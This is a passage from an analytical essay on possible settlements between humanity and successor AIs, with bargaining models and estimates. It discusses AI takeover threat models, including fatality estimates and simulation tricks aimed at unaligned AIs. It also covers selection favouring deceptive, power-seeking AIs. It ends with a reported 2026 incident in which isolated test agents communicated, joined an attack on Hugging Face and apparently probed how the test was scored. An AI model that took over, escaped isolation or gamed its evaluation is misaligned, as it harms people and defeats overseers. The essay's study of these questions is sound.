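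Prisco replies that a small part can shape a much larger whole. When he was about five, he feared that growing up meant dying and being replaced by someone else. He did change almost completely, yet he feels he is still that child. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* makes a similar comparison to argue the opposite. Adults remember nothing of being babies and have only other people's word that the baby in the photograph is them. If an upload were connected that loosely to the person who entered the machine, uploading might amount to that person's death. The two examples differ mostly in memory, which suggests that slow changes that preserve memories are safer than sudden ones.

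People could disagree about this and still let everyone choose, provided the choice was free. Moravec's banishment rule would help, since people on Earth wouldn't have to compete with enhanced neighbours for jobs or land. But it would separate families, perhaps permanently. Prisco's embassy is gentler, because people could leave at any age, and uploads who missed having a body could live in a human-like one.

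Humanity might still dwindle if too many people left. Suppose 10 per cent of each generation left before having children, and the women who stayed had an average of 2.1 children, just enough to replace those who stayed. A population of 8 billion would fall to about 41 million after 50 generations, or roughly 1,300 years. If the women who stayed had about 2.3 children on average, the population would remain stable. Voluntary departure could therefore continue for ever without ending humanity.

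This arrangement covers only what happens to people. AIs that had never been human would gain nothing from it, so it would have to be combined with another arrangement for them.

### Postponing the decision

Humans could also stay in charge for now and decide about succession later. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes something similar in *The Precipice* (2020). He wants humanity to first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then spend a "long reflection" working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. In the meantime, AIs could advise people and cure diseases, but humans would make the final decision.

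Waiting would put very little of the universe out of reach. Ord estimates that each year cosmic expansion takes away about one five-billionth of the galaxies we could reach. Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore lose about two millionths of them. People who give priority to reducing suffering should welcome the delay, because it would keep vast numbers of digital minds from being created before anyone knew how to prevent their suffering.

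Bentham's Bulldog also wants humans to make decisions with AI advice for a while, but argues that this shouldn't become permanent because people rarely change their lives even when an argument convinces them. Many people who think eating meat is wrong still eat it. People accept the advice they find easiest to follow, so the errors that remain will be the ones they least want to correct. He expects that past societies with AI advisers would have corrected some of their worst practices and kept others.

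He also questions whether waiting is safer, because human control can become permanent too and people have preserved harmful institutions for centuries. That is true, but human rulers die and their subjects can overthrow them, whereas a superintelligent government might be able to prevent any challenge for ever. If both kinds of rule might go wrong, it makes sense to start with the one that is easier to escape.

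Successionists could reasonably suspect that a succession postponed for reflection would never happen. Bentham's Bulldog prefers Dan Faggella's "worthy successor" to the "eternal hominid kingdom", and a period of reflection that never ended would be such a kingdom. To reassure successionists, people could agree at the start on conditions for ending the reflection, such as Bentham's Bulldog's six, and on who would judge whether AIs had met them.

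### How the arrangements compare

The scores below assume that each arrangement works as its supporters intend and that AIs outside a reserve govern themselves. "Deferred" means humans would decide later.

| | Reserve | AI government with human territory | Shared institutions | Voluntary transformation | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better minds** | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Deferred |
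| **Evolution** | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Deferred |
| **Less suffering** | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| **Fairness to AIs** | Mostly | Mostly | Fully | No | No |
| **Level 1: lifetimes** | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| **Level 2: generations** | Fully | Fully | Mostly | Mostly | Fully |
| **Level 3: self-government** | Fully | Fully | No | Mostly | Fully |
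| **Level 4: final say** | No | Partly | No | No | Fully |

Some of these scores are open to dispute:

- **Better minds.** Shared institutions get only "partly" because a mixed electorate would want resources for many other things. Voluntary transformation gets "mostly" because uploads could improve themselves and multiply in space.
- **Evolution.** No arrangement gets "fully", because each protects humans from competition in some way, and those who think the fittest should always prevail would object to that.
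- **Less suffering.** AI government scores better than a plain reserve because its AIs would try to prevent suffering everywhere outside the human territory. Postponement gets "mostly" because it delays the creation of vast digital populations, even though farm animals would go on suffering.
- **Fairness to AIs.** A reserve run on Moravec's lines would score "no" if the robots on Earth were moral patients. AI government falls short of "fully" because ordinary digital minds might have no vote. Postponement gets "no" because AIs that were our equals might wait thousands of years for theirs.
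- **Level 2.** A digital majority could restrict human births under shared institutions, and too many people might leave under voluntary transformation.
- **Level 3.** Shared institutions give humans no territory of their own. Voluntary transformation lets them govern themselves only if those who transform live elsewhere.
- **Level 4.** AI government gets "partly" because humans could take power back in the early years. Voluntary transformation gets "no" because unmodified humans would have no authority over the Exes, although anyone who counts Exes as human would give it a higher score.

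## When would both sides get most of what they value?

Successionists and defenders of humanity could each get much of what they want from most of these arrangements, but neither will agree to one if they expect to do better by refusing. Agreement therefore depends partly on what would happen without a deal and how much each side would gain from having more of the universe.

### Moral trade

People usually trade because they have different needs or tastes, but Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that they can also trade because they have different moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice, but they both think the trade makes the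 world better.

Even people who want opposite things can trade if they both value something else. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it, their donations would roughly cancel out, so they could both give the money to Oxfam instead. A successionist and a defender of humanity who planned to campaign against each other could make the same kind of deal, for instance by funding research into whether AIs can suffer.

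Moral trade already happens on a small scale. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped Al Gore supporters in safe states swap votes with Ralph Nader supporters in swing states. Gore gained votes where they might decide the result, and Nader kept the same national total.

Ord works out whether two people can trade by scoring every option by each person's moral view and comparing the scores with those of the default, which is what would happen without a trade. The two will freely agree only to an option that both prefer to the default. A deal is most attractive when both sides think they might lose. Someone who is certain that AIs will get everything anyway has no reason to promise humans the Earth, and someone who is certain that governments will ban superintelligence has no reason to offer AIs other galaxies.

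Each party also needs to believe that the other wouldn't have done their part anyway. Victoria gains nothing from Paul's promise if he was already about to give up meat. In Prisco's scenario, most of the machines leave the solar system of their own accord, so humans would gain nothing by making concessions to get them to leave.

### Linear and satiable values

A value is linear if it doubles whenever the resources devoted to it double. Shiller's case for replacement appeals to a linear value, because twice as much energy can support twice as many happy digital minds. A value is satiable if limited resources nearly fulfil it. Frick's reason for wanting humanity to survive appeals to a satiable value.

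Most of the reasons for keeping humanity at levels 2 and 3 are satiable, since human generations can continue and govern themselves on one planet. Successionist values are more often linear, with exceptions such as the wish for greater minds to exist, which needs only enough room for those minds.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes the trade that this difference allows. People with common-sense values would turn the Milky Way into the best society they can imagine, and total utilitarians would do the same with every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards, although the common-sense group would have only about one in 20 billion of the reachable stars.

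The two sides may also want different places, or the same places at different times. Defenders of humanity tend to care most about the solar system and the people now alive. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible shouldn't care where those minds live, or whether they come into existence a century later.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. For each standard, the table gives the value of each division as a percentage of the best outcome. They supply the figures for the compromise. The 0.1 per cent figure is based on the assumption that super-beneficiaries get a thousand times as much well-being as humans from the same resources.

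| Division | For a total utilitarian | For an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.1% | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | Perhaps over 90% |

The utilitarian figure for the compromise is right, because AIs lose only a ten-thousandth of the resources. The human figure depends on how much there is to divide. World income is now about $125 trillion a year, and 0.01 per cent of that is less than $2 per person. Humans would keep their present income only if the total grew ten thousandfold. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world richer by many factors of ten, so their figure for humans assumes a much wealthier future.

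Access to space would make even a small human share enormous. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A ten-thousandth of the stars in the affectable universe is about 25 million stars for each person now alive.

Shulman and Bostrom don't derive the 90 per cent figure, but we can get a similar result by assuming that every tenfold increase in energy is worth the same to humans, starting from the sunlight the Earth gets now. If every star were as bright as the Sun, all the stars in the affectable universe would provide between 30 and 31 such increases. If humans gave up 99.99 per cent of the stars, they would lose four of these increases and keep about 87 per cent of the possible gain. They would lose even less if the value they get from extra energy levels off faster than this.

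Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it makes sense to make the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely. People who are unsure which moral view is right can treat the compromise as a hedge, and people who are sure may still want to avoid a conflict. Shulman and Bostrom would also add measures to prevent extreme misery among digital minds, even if these left humans somewhat worse off, because people with nearly any moral view would want to avoid such misery.

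### A split or a fight

A simple model shows why both sides might prefer a compromise to a fight. Let s be the share of all resources that humans get. The AI side's value is linear:

A = 1 − s.

The human side's value levels off early:

H = s(1 + c) / (s + c),

where c is a small number that determines how soon it levels off. Both values run from 0 to 1. If c is one millionth, humans get about half of what they want from a millionth of the resources.

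Suppose the two sides fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. Each side's expected value is then 0.5, even if the fight destroys nothing.

| Outcome | Value to the AI side | Value to the human side |
|---|---|---|
| A fight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Humans get 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 0.5 |
| Humans get 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| Humans get 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Humans get 50% | 0.5 | 0.999999 |

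Any human share between about one millionth and one half is better for both sides than fighting, but they would still have to bargain over the exact share. A well-known rule from the mathematician John Nash is to choose the division that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains over the default. In this example, the rule gives humans about 0.1 per cent, and each side gets 99.9 per cent of what it wants.

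A deal is possible even if humans would probably lose a fight. If they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, the AI side could expect 0.999 from fighting and would do slightly better by giving them 0.01 per cent. But the AI side would gain only 0.0009 from the deal, while the value to humans would rise from 0.001 to 0.99. The AI side's gain shrinks as humans become weaker, so it has less reason to make a deal.

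### When both sides want everything

The gain disappears if the human side's value is linear too. Then H = s, and the two values add up to 1 however the sides divide the resources. An equal split gives each side 0.5, the same as it could expect from a fight, and any other split leaves one side worse off than fighting. The sides can then gain only by avoiding the destruction a war would cause. If a war destroyed a fifth of all resources, each side could expect 0.4 from it, so an equal split would give each side a quarter more. That is a good reason not to fight, but each side would still get only half of what it wants.

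Some defenders of humanity may have linear values, meaning they think each additional happy human makes the future better by the same amount. They would want every galaxy for humans. Panickssery's wish to see human descendants spread over the planets suggests a similar view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think linear values may become more common as people get richer. Once people have satisfied the wants that level off, they spend the rest of their money on wants that don't. These wants may be altruistic, but someone might equally want galaxies as collector's items, endless blissful copies of themselves, or more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. People who would now be content with a good life on Earth might demand much more once they were a million times richer, so the timing of negotiations between the two sides could matter a great deal.

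Successionists might also find it easier to trade with defenders of humanity than with one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship is important but worship different gods, and a third who cares mainly about the environment. Either believer probably has more to gain from a deal with the environmentalist than with the other believer. Likewise, someone who wants to fill the galaxies with the happiest possible minds is competing with someone who wants to fill them with minds that never stop evolving, but neither is competing with a person who wants the Earth for humans.

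### Goods that both sides value

Two sides that value resources linearly can still gain if the same resources serve both. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Enhanced human descendants might also serve both sides, if defenders counted them as human and successionists thought their lives were good enough. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two equal parties can at most double what they get this way.

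The paper describes a much larger gain from things that everyone values a little. Suppose that a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own copies. Acting separately, they all make copies. If they agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own standards. Forethought calls goods like these moral public goods.

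If n owners have equal resources, they all gain by switching from their private goods to a shared one when each values the shared good more than 1/n as much as their private one. With only two owners, each must value it more than half as much. Humans and AIs bargaining as two blocs would therefore need to have a great deal in common already, while a slight shared concern would be enough if they bargained as millions of separate owners.

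Human survival might be a moral public good. If a million AIs each cared about it slightly, perhaps none would give up the Earth's resources alone, but each might gladly give up a millionth of them. But each would prefer that the others contribute instead. Governments usually deal with this problem through taxes, and Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. Voluntary contracts would be harder to arrange, because an AI could avoid contributing by altering itself to stop caring about the good.

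The argument doesn't work for all preferences. Some people might spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, even if the same resources secured more of those goods. Cooperation wouldn't then lead them to spend more.

### If variety matters

Successionists may not need every galaxy either. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft, MacAskill objects that most theories of what makes a population good imply that we should fill the universe with copies of whichever mind produces well-being most efficiently. He thinks a world with many kinds of excellent lives would be better.

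MacAskill pictures possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel. A good experience lights up its own point and the area around it. Further experiences of the same kind add less and less light, and no area can get brighter than a fixed limit.

In a simplified version with nine areas, an area with x units of well-being adds x / (x + 1) to the value of the world. A billion units in one area add almost 1, and another billion adds only about half a billionth more. A single unit in an empty area adds 0.5. If AIs had already filled the universe with their own kinds of happiness, and human experiences belonged to an area that was still empty, the Earth would be far more valuable with humans on it than with more AIs.

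This resembles Hong's theory, but it uses similarity between experiences instead of groups. It would also make successionists easier to satisfy, because on this view there is a limit to how good the universe can get, and they could get close to that limit without the Earth.

The theory supports a human reserve only under certain conditions, and MacAskill doesn't apply it to a settlement between humans and AIs. AIs could simulate human lives, which would provide the same variety without any biological humans. MacAskill also suggests that value might rise almost linearly until there were enormous numbers of near-copies, in which case the value of a smaller AI civilisation would still be almost proportional to its size. He sees suffering as the greatest difficulty for the view. If the badness of suffering also levels off, adding more of it to a world that already contains a great deal does hardly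 any harm, which is very hard to believe.

### Threats and other obstacles

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect everyone to come to agree about what is valuable. They think the most likely route to a future that achieves most of the value possible is for some people to aim at what is truly good and trade with everyone else. They see this as grounds for some optimism, but MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

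Several things could prevent a good trade. If a few people hold all the power, most moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. An irreversible decision might rule out a deal before anyone proposes it. Majority rule can also prevent a trade, because a majority can ban something that it cares little about but a minority cares about enormously. For instance, human voters might ban digital minds in every galaxy, even though most of them had no plans for other galaxies and successionists would lose nearly everything they value.

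Threats could do even more damage. One side could threaten to make the world worse by the other's standards unless it gets its way, rather than offering something the other wants in trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. An AI could similarly threaten to create tormented copies of people, and a human government could threaten to torment digital minds.

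Suppose people use a thousandth of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest well. If bad things count ten times as much as good ones, the world loses about 1 per cent of its value. If they count a thousand times as much, the bad outweighs all the good. The table shows how likely MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is to achieve most of the possible value, depending on which kind of moral view is correct.

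| The correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Satiable, and bad things don't weigh heavily** | Likely | Likely |
| **Satiable, and bad things weigh heavily** | Unlikely | Likely |
| **Linear** | Uncertain at best | Unlikely |

The first row applies if good and bad things offset one another. On some satiable views, the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things have separate limits. A large civilisation might reach both limits, and its future would then be no better than if nothing existed.

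Linear views do badly because their supporters have to compete with everyone else who wants more galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would still make up only one in a hundred of the people with linear preferences.

These results support giving humans a reserve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should aim to satisfy views that need only a small fraction of all resources, because we would give up so little by doing so. They also think it is worth giving up a lot to prevent threats, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent them, or that such a system would last. Even threats that nobody carries out can do harm, because people who refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources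 to people who are willing to.

### Who cannot be satisfied by a split?

Moorhouse has since contrasted "humanity forever" views with views like Faggella's. To someone with the first kind of view, a future directed by AIs might seem empty of what people now care about, even if nothing in it were morally offensive. According to views like Faggella's, a great future has to be radically different from the present. Moorhouse thinks people on both sides want to avoid obvious catastrophes but may disagree profoundly about what should come next. He says they might be able to trade.

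Whether both sides can get most of what they value depends on what "humanity forever" means. A reserve for humans is enough if it means that humans should always exist, but no division of the universe will satisfy people who think humans should always rule. In the model, someone who objects to AI rule anywhere assigns a value of 1 to humans controlling everything and 0 to any other outcome. They would therefore rather fight for everything at even odds, which is worth 0.5 to them, than accept 99 per cent of the universe, which is worth 0. Successionists who think that the fittest must prevail, or that one wise successor should direct all life, also have all-or-nothing values.

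Ord suggests a lottery for cases where two sides can't find a compromise that both prefer to the default. A lottery would give each side the same chance of winning as it would have in a fight, without the destruction. But hardly anyone who lost the lottery would hand over the universe.

Some opponents of AI rule could still accept a split. If they fear that AIs elsewhere would eventually threaten the Earth, a reliable guarantee of its safety would answer their objection. If they are horrified by what AIs might do in other galaxies, the two sides could agree to ban the worst of it. But people who think the whole future belongs to humans by right would object even to a distant galaxy of happy, harmless AIs.

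People who think every human life is bad on balance, including some with strict suffering-focused views, would see any reserve for humans as a loss. They might still accept one in return for safeguards against digital suffering, but not if they thought no benefit to others could justify creating a human.

Some people consider human extinction or the servitude of AIs a wrong that nothing can offset. They wouldn't help end humanity or enslave AIs, however many happy minds resulted. Ord notes that people with moral rules of this kind can still trade, as long as the deal doesn't require them to break one. A reserve for humans might satisfy them without any compensation, because humanity would survive and the AIs outside could be free.

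People who won't tolerate any servitude of digital minds could accept a split of the universe only if humans agreed to ban such servitude in their own territory. With 0.01 per cent of the affectable universe, humans would control about 200 million billion stars, enough to support vast numbers of enslaved digital minds. The "unfettered control" that Bentham's Bulldog offers humans would permit this.

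It is harder to satisfy someone who refuses to accept any risk of human extinction, whatever the benefit. They would have to reject every settlement that AIs might break, and nearly every alternative too, since war or disease could end humanity even without AIs.

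## Would an agreement to keep humanity last once AIs hold the power?

An agreement can suit both sides when they make it and still fail a century later. Before AIs take charge, humans can bargain because they own the computers and power stations and can refuse to hand them over. Afterwards, humans have little left to withhold, and if the AIs took the Earth, no court could make them give it back. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side will gain the power to break its promise and can't prove beforehand that it won't do so.

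In the simple bargaining model, the AI side agrees to give humans 0.01 per cent of all resources, because keeping the rest is worth 0.9999 to it, far more than the 0.5 it could expect from a fight at even odds. Once the AIs are in control, they can break the agreement and raise that value to 1 at almost no risk. The gain is very small, but humans will keep their share only if the AIs have some reason not to take it.

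### Would AIs spare a little sunlight?

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and some accelerationists conclude that AIs wouldn't bother to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, replied in 2024 that Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, won't send a stranger $77 just because he has about $170 billion. That $77 is the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth's share of sunlight. An AI collecting the Sun's energy would do slightly worse at everything it wanted if it left a gap for the Earth, so it would leave one only if it wanted something on Earth to survive.

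Yudkowsky denies only that abundance by itself protects humans. He adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Some readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so very rich people do spend a little on others. But he chose the causes, and an AI with a little to give away might prefer another cause to humanity. Humans have the advantage of already existing, so an AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them.

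Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes much the same case as Yudkowsky. In a long reply, Paul Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on almost anything they care about faintly, including gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano sees many ways an AI might come to care that much about the civilisation that created it. Soares answers that an AI with a faint interest in something like humans might build its own improved version of them. He compares this to people who preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. An improved version would not satisfy anyone who values humans as the particular beings they are.

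There is also a difference between caring slightly and giving up a small share. Suppose an AI thinks human survival is worth as much as whatever it could do with h stars, and a reserve costs it k stars. It will keep the reserve only if

h > k.

For an AI with linear values, the number of stars it owns makes no difference to whether it keeps the reserve. If keeping the reserve means giving up one star, and the AI values human survival at a thousandth of a star, it would give humans nothing, even if it owned every star in the affectable universe. Christiano's argument works better for an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for minor concerns, as many people do.

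Humans might instead earn their sunlight by working. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that the law assumes both countries continue to exist. It didn't save horses from slaughter when cars arrived. Suppose the land and sunlight that support one person would earn an AI 1,000 units of whatever it wants, while the person's work earns it one unit. The AI would gain from trade, but it would gain far more by taking the land.

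Matthew Barnett replied that taking the land has drawbacks for the AI too. People would fight back, the legal system might punish the AI, and other agents would stop trusting it. These drawbacks depend on what kind of society the AIs live in, and they could be serious even if human work were worth nothing.

A stranger proposal is to make AIs unsure whether they have really taken over. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends this idea, which goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Humans who kept control in some other part of reality could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that spared humans. A real AI might then spare the Earth in case it was in a simulation. Soares doesn't think such reasoning will save anyone. The AI would also have to accept the argument early, perhaps before it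 could run large simulations of its own to judge whether the offer was real. Keeping humans would require it to give up the most at that stage.

### The costs that come early

AIs would build on the Earth long before they had surrounded the Sun with collectors. Nearly all the energy that reactors produce ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and people now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy. The planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it has to radiate. If industry added heat equal to 10 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, the Earth would therefore warm by about

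255 × (1.1^¼ − 1) ≈ 6 °C,

leaving out feedbacks such as melting ice. That is about 600 times present energy use, which industry would reach after a little more than nine doublings. If it doubled every year, much of the Earth could become unliveable within about a decade.

Christiano thinks this kind of damage matters much more than the loss of sunlight. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AIs by about a month. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Toby Ord's estimate of how quickly galaxies move out of reach implies that a month's delay would lose about one 60-billionth of the reachable galaxies.

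Some AIs would mind the delay much more. An AI that discounted the future by 10 per cent a year would count a month's delay as a loss of nearly 1 per cent. Redwood Research adds that such an impatient AI would be more willing to make a deal, because it would care less about distant gains. Competition between AIs is more dangerous than impatience. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival's industry is then twice as large as its own, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. The AIs as a group lose almost nothing, but the one that paused might lose a war. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares thinks one AI might get so far ahead that any such conflict would be short.

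*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also locates the danger in this transition. It argues that mature AIs would have no use for humans, and so no reason to exploit them as people exploit farm animals, and that keeping humans would take few resources. But in the discussion below the essay, the author concedes that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone now alive die early and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

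If misaligned AIs seize power, Redwood Research puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all people to die. It gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough. Together these give

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7,

or about a 70 per cent chance that slight motivation exists and is enough to stop industry from killing most people. One reader put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back instead of waiting for industry to kill them.

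These numbers are all guesses, and they leave out AIs that gain power through deals they mostly keep. That makes them better estimates of what would happen without an agreement than of how likely an agreement is to fail. But they suggest that a promise about the distant future isn't enough. An agreement should also limit heavy industry on Earth from the start, while humans can still check whether the AIs are obeying.

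### Would property rights protect humans?

Some people expect the law to protect humans, and think that shares in an AI company might one day buy moons or galaxies. Sceptics reply that a property right is an entry in a government database, worth only as much as the power that enforces it. The Aztecs' wealth didn't protect them from the Spanish. AIs might respect one another's property and ignore humanity's, much as people ignore the territory that a dog marks. Even an AI that obeyed every contract could talk people into signing everything away. And an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

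One answer is that companies may succeed in training AIs to obey the law and their instructions. Such AIs could preserve today's institutions, and nobody with power would have much reason to abolish money. This is a good answer for a world in which humans remain in charge, but it assumes away the commitment problem.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), argues that human property could survive even among AIs that don't care about people. If AIs seized it, each AI would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next, and would become less willing to work and invest. Assadi gives the example of Alaska. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take its wealth, about $1 trillion, and could easily win a war over it. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because taking it would destroy trust in everyone's property. If he is right, humans could keep their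 land without doing any useful work, provided that they and the AIs owned property under the same system. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says he thinks this is the best way, but that he doesn't argue for that in the essay.

Assadi admits that the argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it doesn't need anyone's trust. He sees a 5 to 10 per cent chance of an explosive improvement in AI software, which could produce such an AI. The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need property rights, or if they all settle on a rule that only AIs may own things. That rule would be as simple as the present one, and an AI could support it without fearing for its own property. Assadi hopes that by then humans and AIs will work together in so many organisations that nobody will think of them as two sides.

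Assadi's historical examples are mixed. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans, because other tribes then found it harder to trust what they were offered. But that harm didn't stop the government from breaking the treaties.

### How a reserve could fail without a breach

Even if every AI kept its word, the AIs that gave humans the most might gradually lose ground to the others. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection operates, even without genes, wherever things vary, pass on their features, and differ in how well they spread. AIs meet these conditions, because companies and armies will copy the systems that do best against competitors. Hendrycks expects this to favour AIs that deceive, gather power and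 put their own spread ahead of human interests.

How fast selection would erode a reserve depends on how much the reserve costs. Suppose the AIs that support it grow by 10 per cent a year, while others that contribute nothing grow by 11 per cent. If the others start with a thousandth of the economy, they will own half of it after about 760 years. But if supporting the reserve reduces a 10 per cent growth rate by only a billionth of that rate, this will take about 76 billion years. Selection is therefore a serious threat while humans are expensive to keep, or if the agreement restricts AIs in other costly ways, but it would hardly affect a cheap reserve.

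Making sure that later AIs honour the agreement could put an AI at a disadvantage. It has to check its copies and may avoid changing itself in ways that could weaken its commitment, while an AI that doesn't mind what its successors want can copy and redesign itself more freely. Hendrycks suggests designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

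Humans could also lose control from inside the reserve. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. AI could remove that need in the following steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AIs because the AIs are cheaper or better. People earn a smaller share of all income, and companies have less reason to make what people want.
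2. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes from workers. If AIs can also do the work of officials, police and soldiers, rulers have less need of public support, as in some countries that live on oil.
3. AIs produce more and more of the culture, and become people's advisers and companions. Ideas can then spread even if they are bad for humans.
4. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies use their wealth to influence the law, and the culture teaches people to see further automation as normal.

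None of this requires a hostile AI or a broken promise. Kulveit and his co-authors describe society as a whole, but the same could happen in a reserve that relied on AIs for its medicine, food and administration. Its citizens might keep holding elections while AIs made every decision that mattered, which would leave them with level 2 and only the appearance of level 3. They could prevent this by keeping some work and all high offices for humans, but they would be poorer as a result, and every generation would have to accept that.

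### What could hold AIs to their word?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look at the period when humans and AIs can still hurt each other. They explain that a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI would have reason to resist, which would give the company reason to strike first, much as de Garis expects the Terrans to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace than if both attacked.

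Salib and Goldstein don't think a grand peace treaty would solve the problem, because if one side destroyed the other, no one would be left to sue over the breach. Promising AIs that nobody will switch them off isn't enough either, since humans can't credibly show that they will keep the promise as AIs become more capable. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. People could then give AIs computing power in return for things like a cure for cancer. Courts can enforce such small deals, and both sides would have a reason to keep the peace so they could continue trading. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them.

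Suppose trade with humans is worth v a year to the AIs, and the chance that trade continues from one year to the next is p. The expected value of all that trade is

v / (1 − p).

If v is 1 and p is 0.99, this comes to 100, so the AIs should keep the peace unless they would gain more than 100 by attacking. But if human work loses 99 per cent of its value, the total falls to 1, while the land and energy that the AIs could seize are worth as much as before.

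Salib and Goldstein expect human work to remain valuable for longer than many people think, because AIs' time might be too valuable to spend on minor tasks. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that the answer depends largely on whether humans remain better, or at least relatively better, at producing some things. So the proposal is more useful during the transition than after it. But the transition is also when protecting humans requires the greatest sacrifice, so even a temporary peace would be very valuable.

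Later, the agreement would depend more on whether the AIs valued keeping promises for its own sake, the condition missing from Bentham's Bulldog's list. An AI with this value would also want its successors to keep its promises, just as most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children. This would help with the problem Hendrycks describes, because such AIs would try to stop less scrupulous ones from spreading. But people would have to check for this value before the handoff, which is as hard as checking for secret scheming.

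If several AIs were about equally powerful, they could also each promise to defend the reserve against the others. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in this way in 1839, and Britain went to war when Germany invaded in 1914. Belgium regained its independence, but only after four years of occupation. Humans in a reserve might not survive a similar war between AIs. Rival AIs would also have more reason to race one another on Earth, which Christiano fears. Several powers would therefore protect humans best if they first agreed to limit industry on Earth and each had its own reasons to stop the others from taking the planet.

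### What the 2026 incidents show

Several incidents in 2026 offer some evidence of how well AIs keep to limits. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

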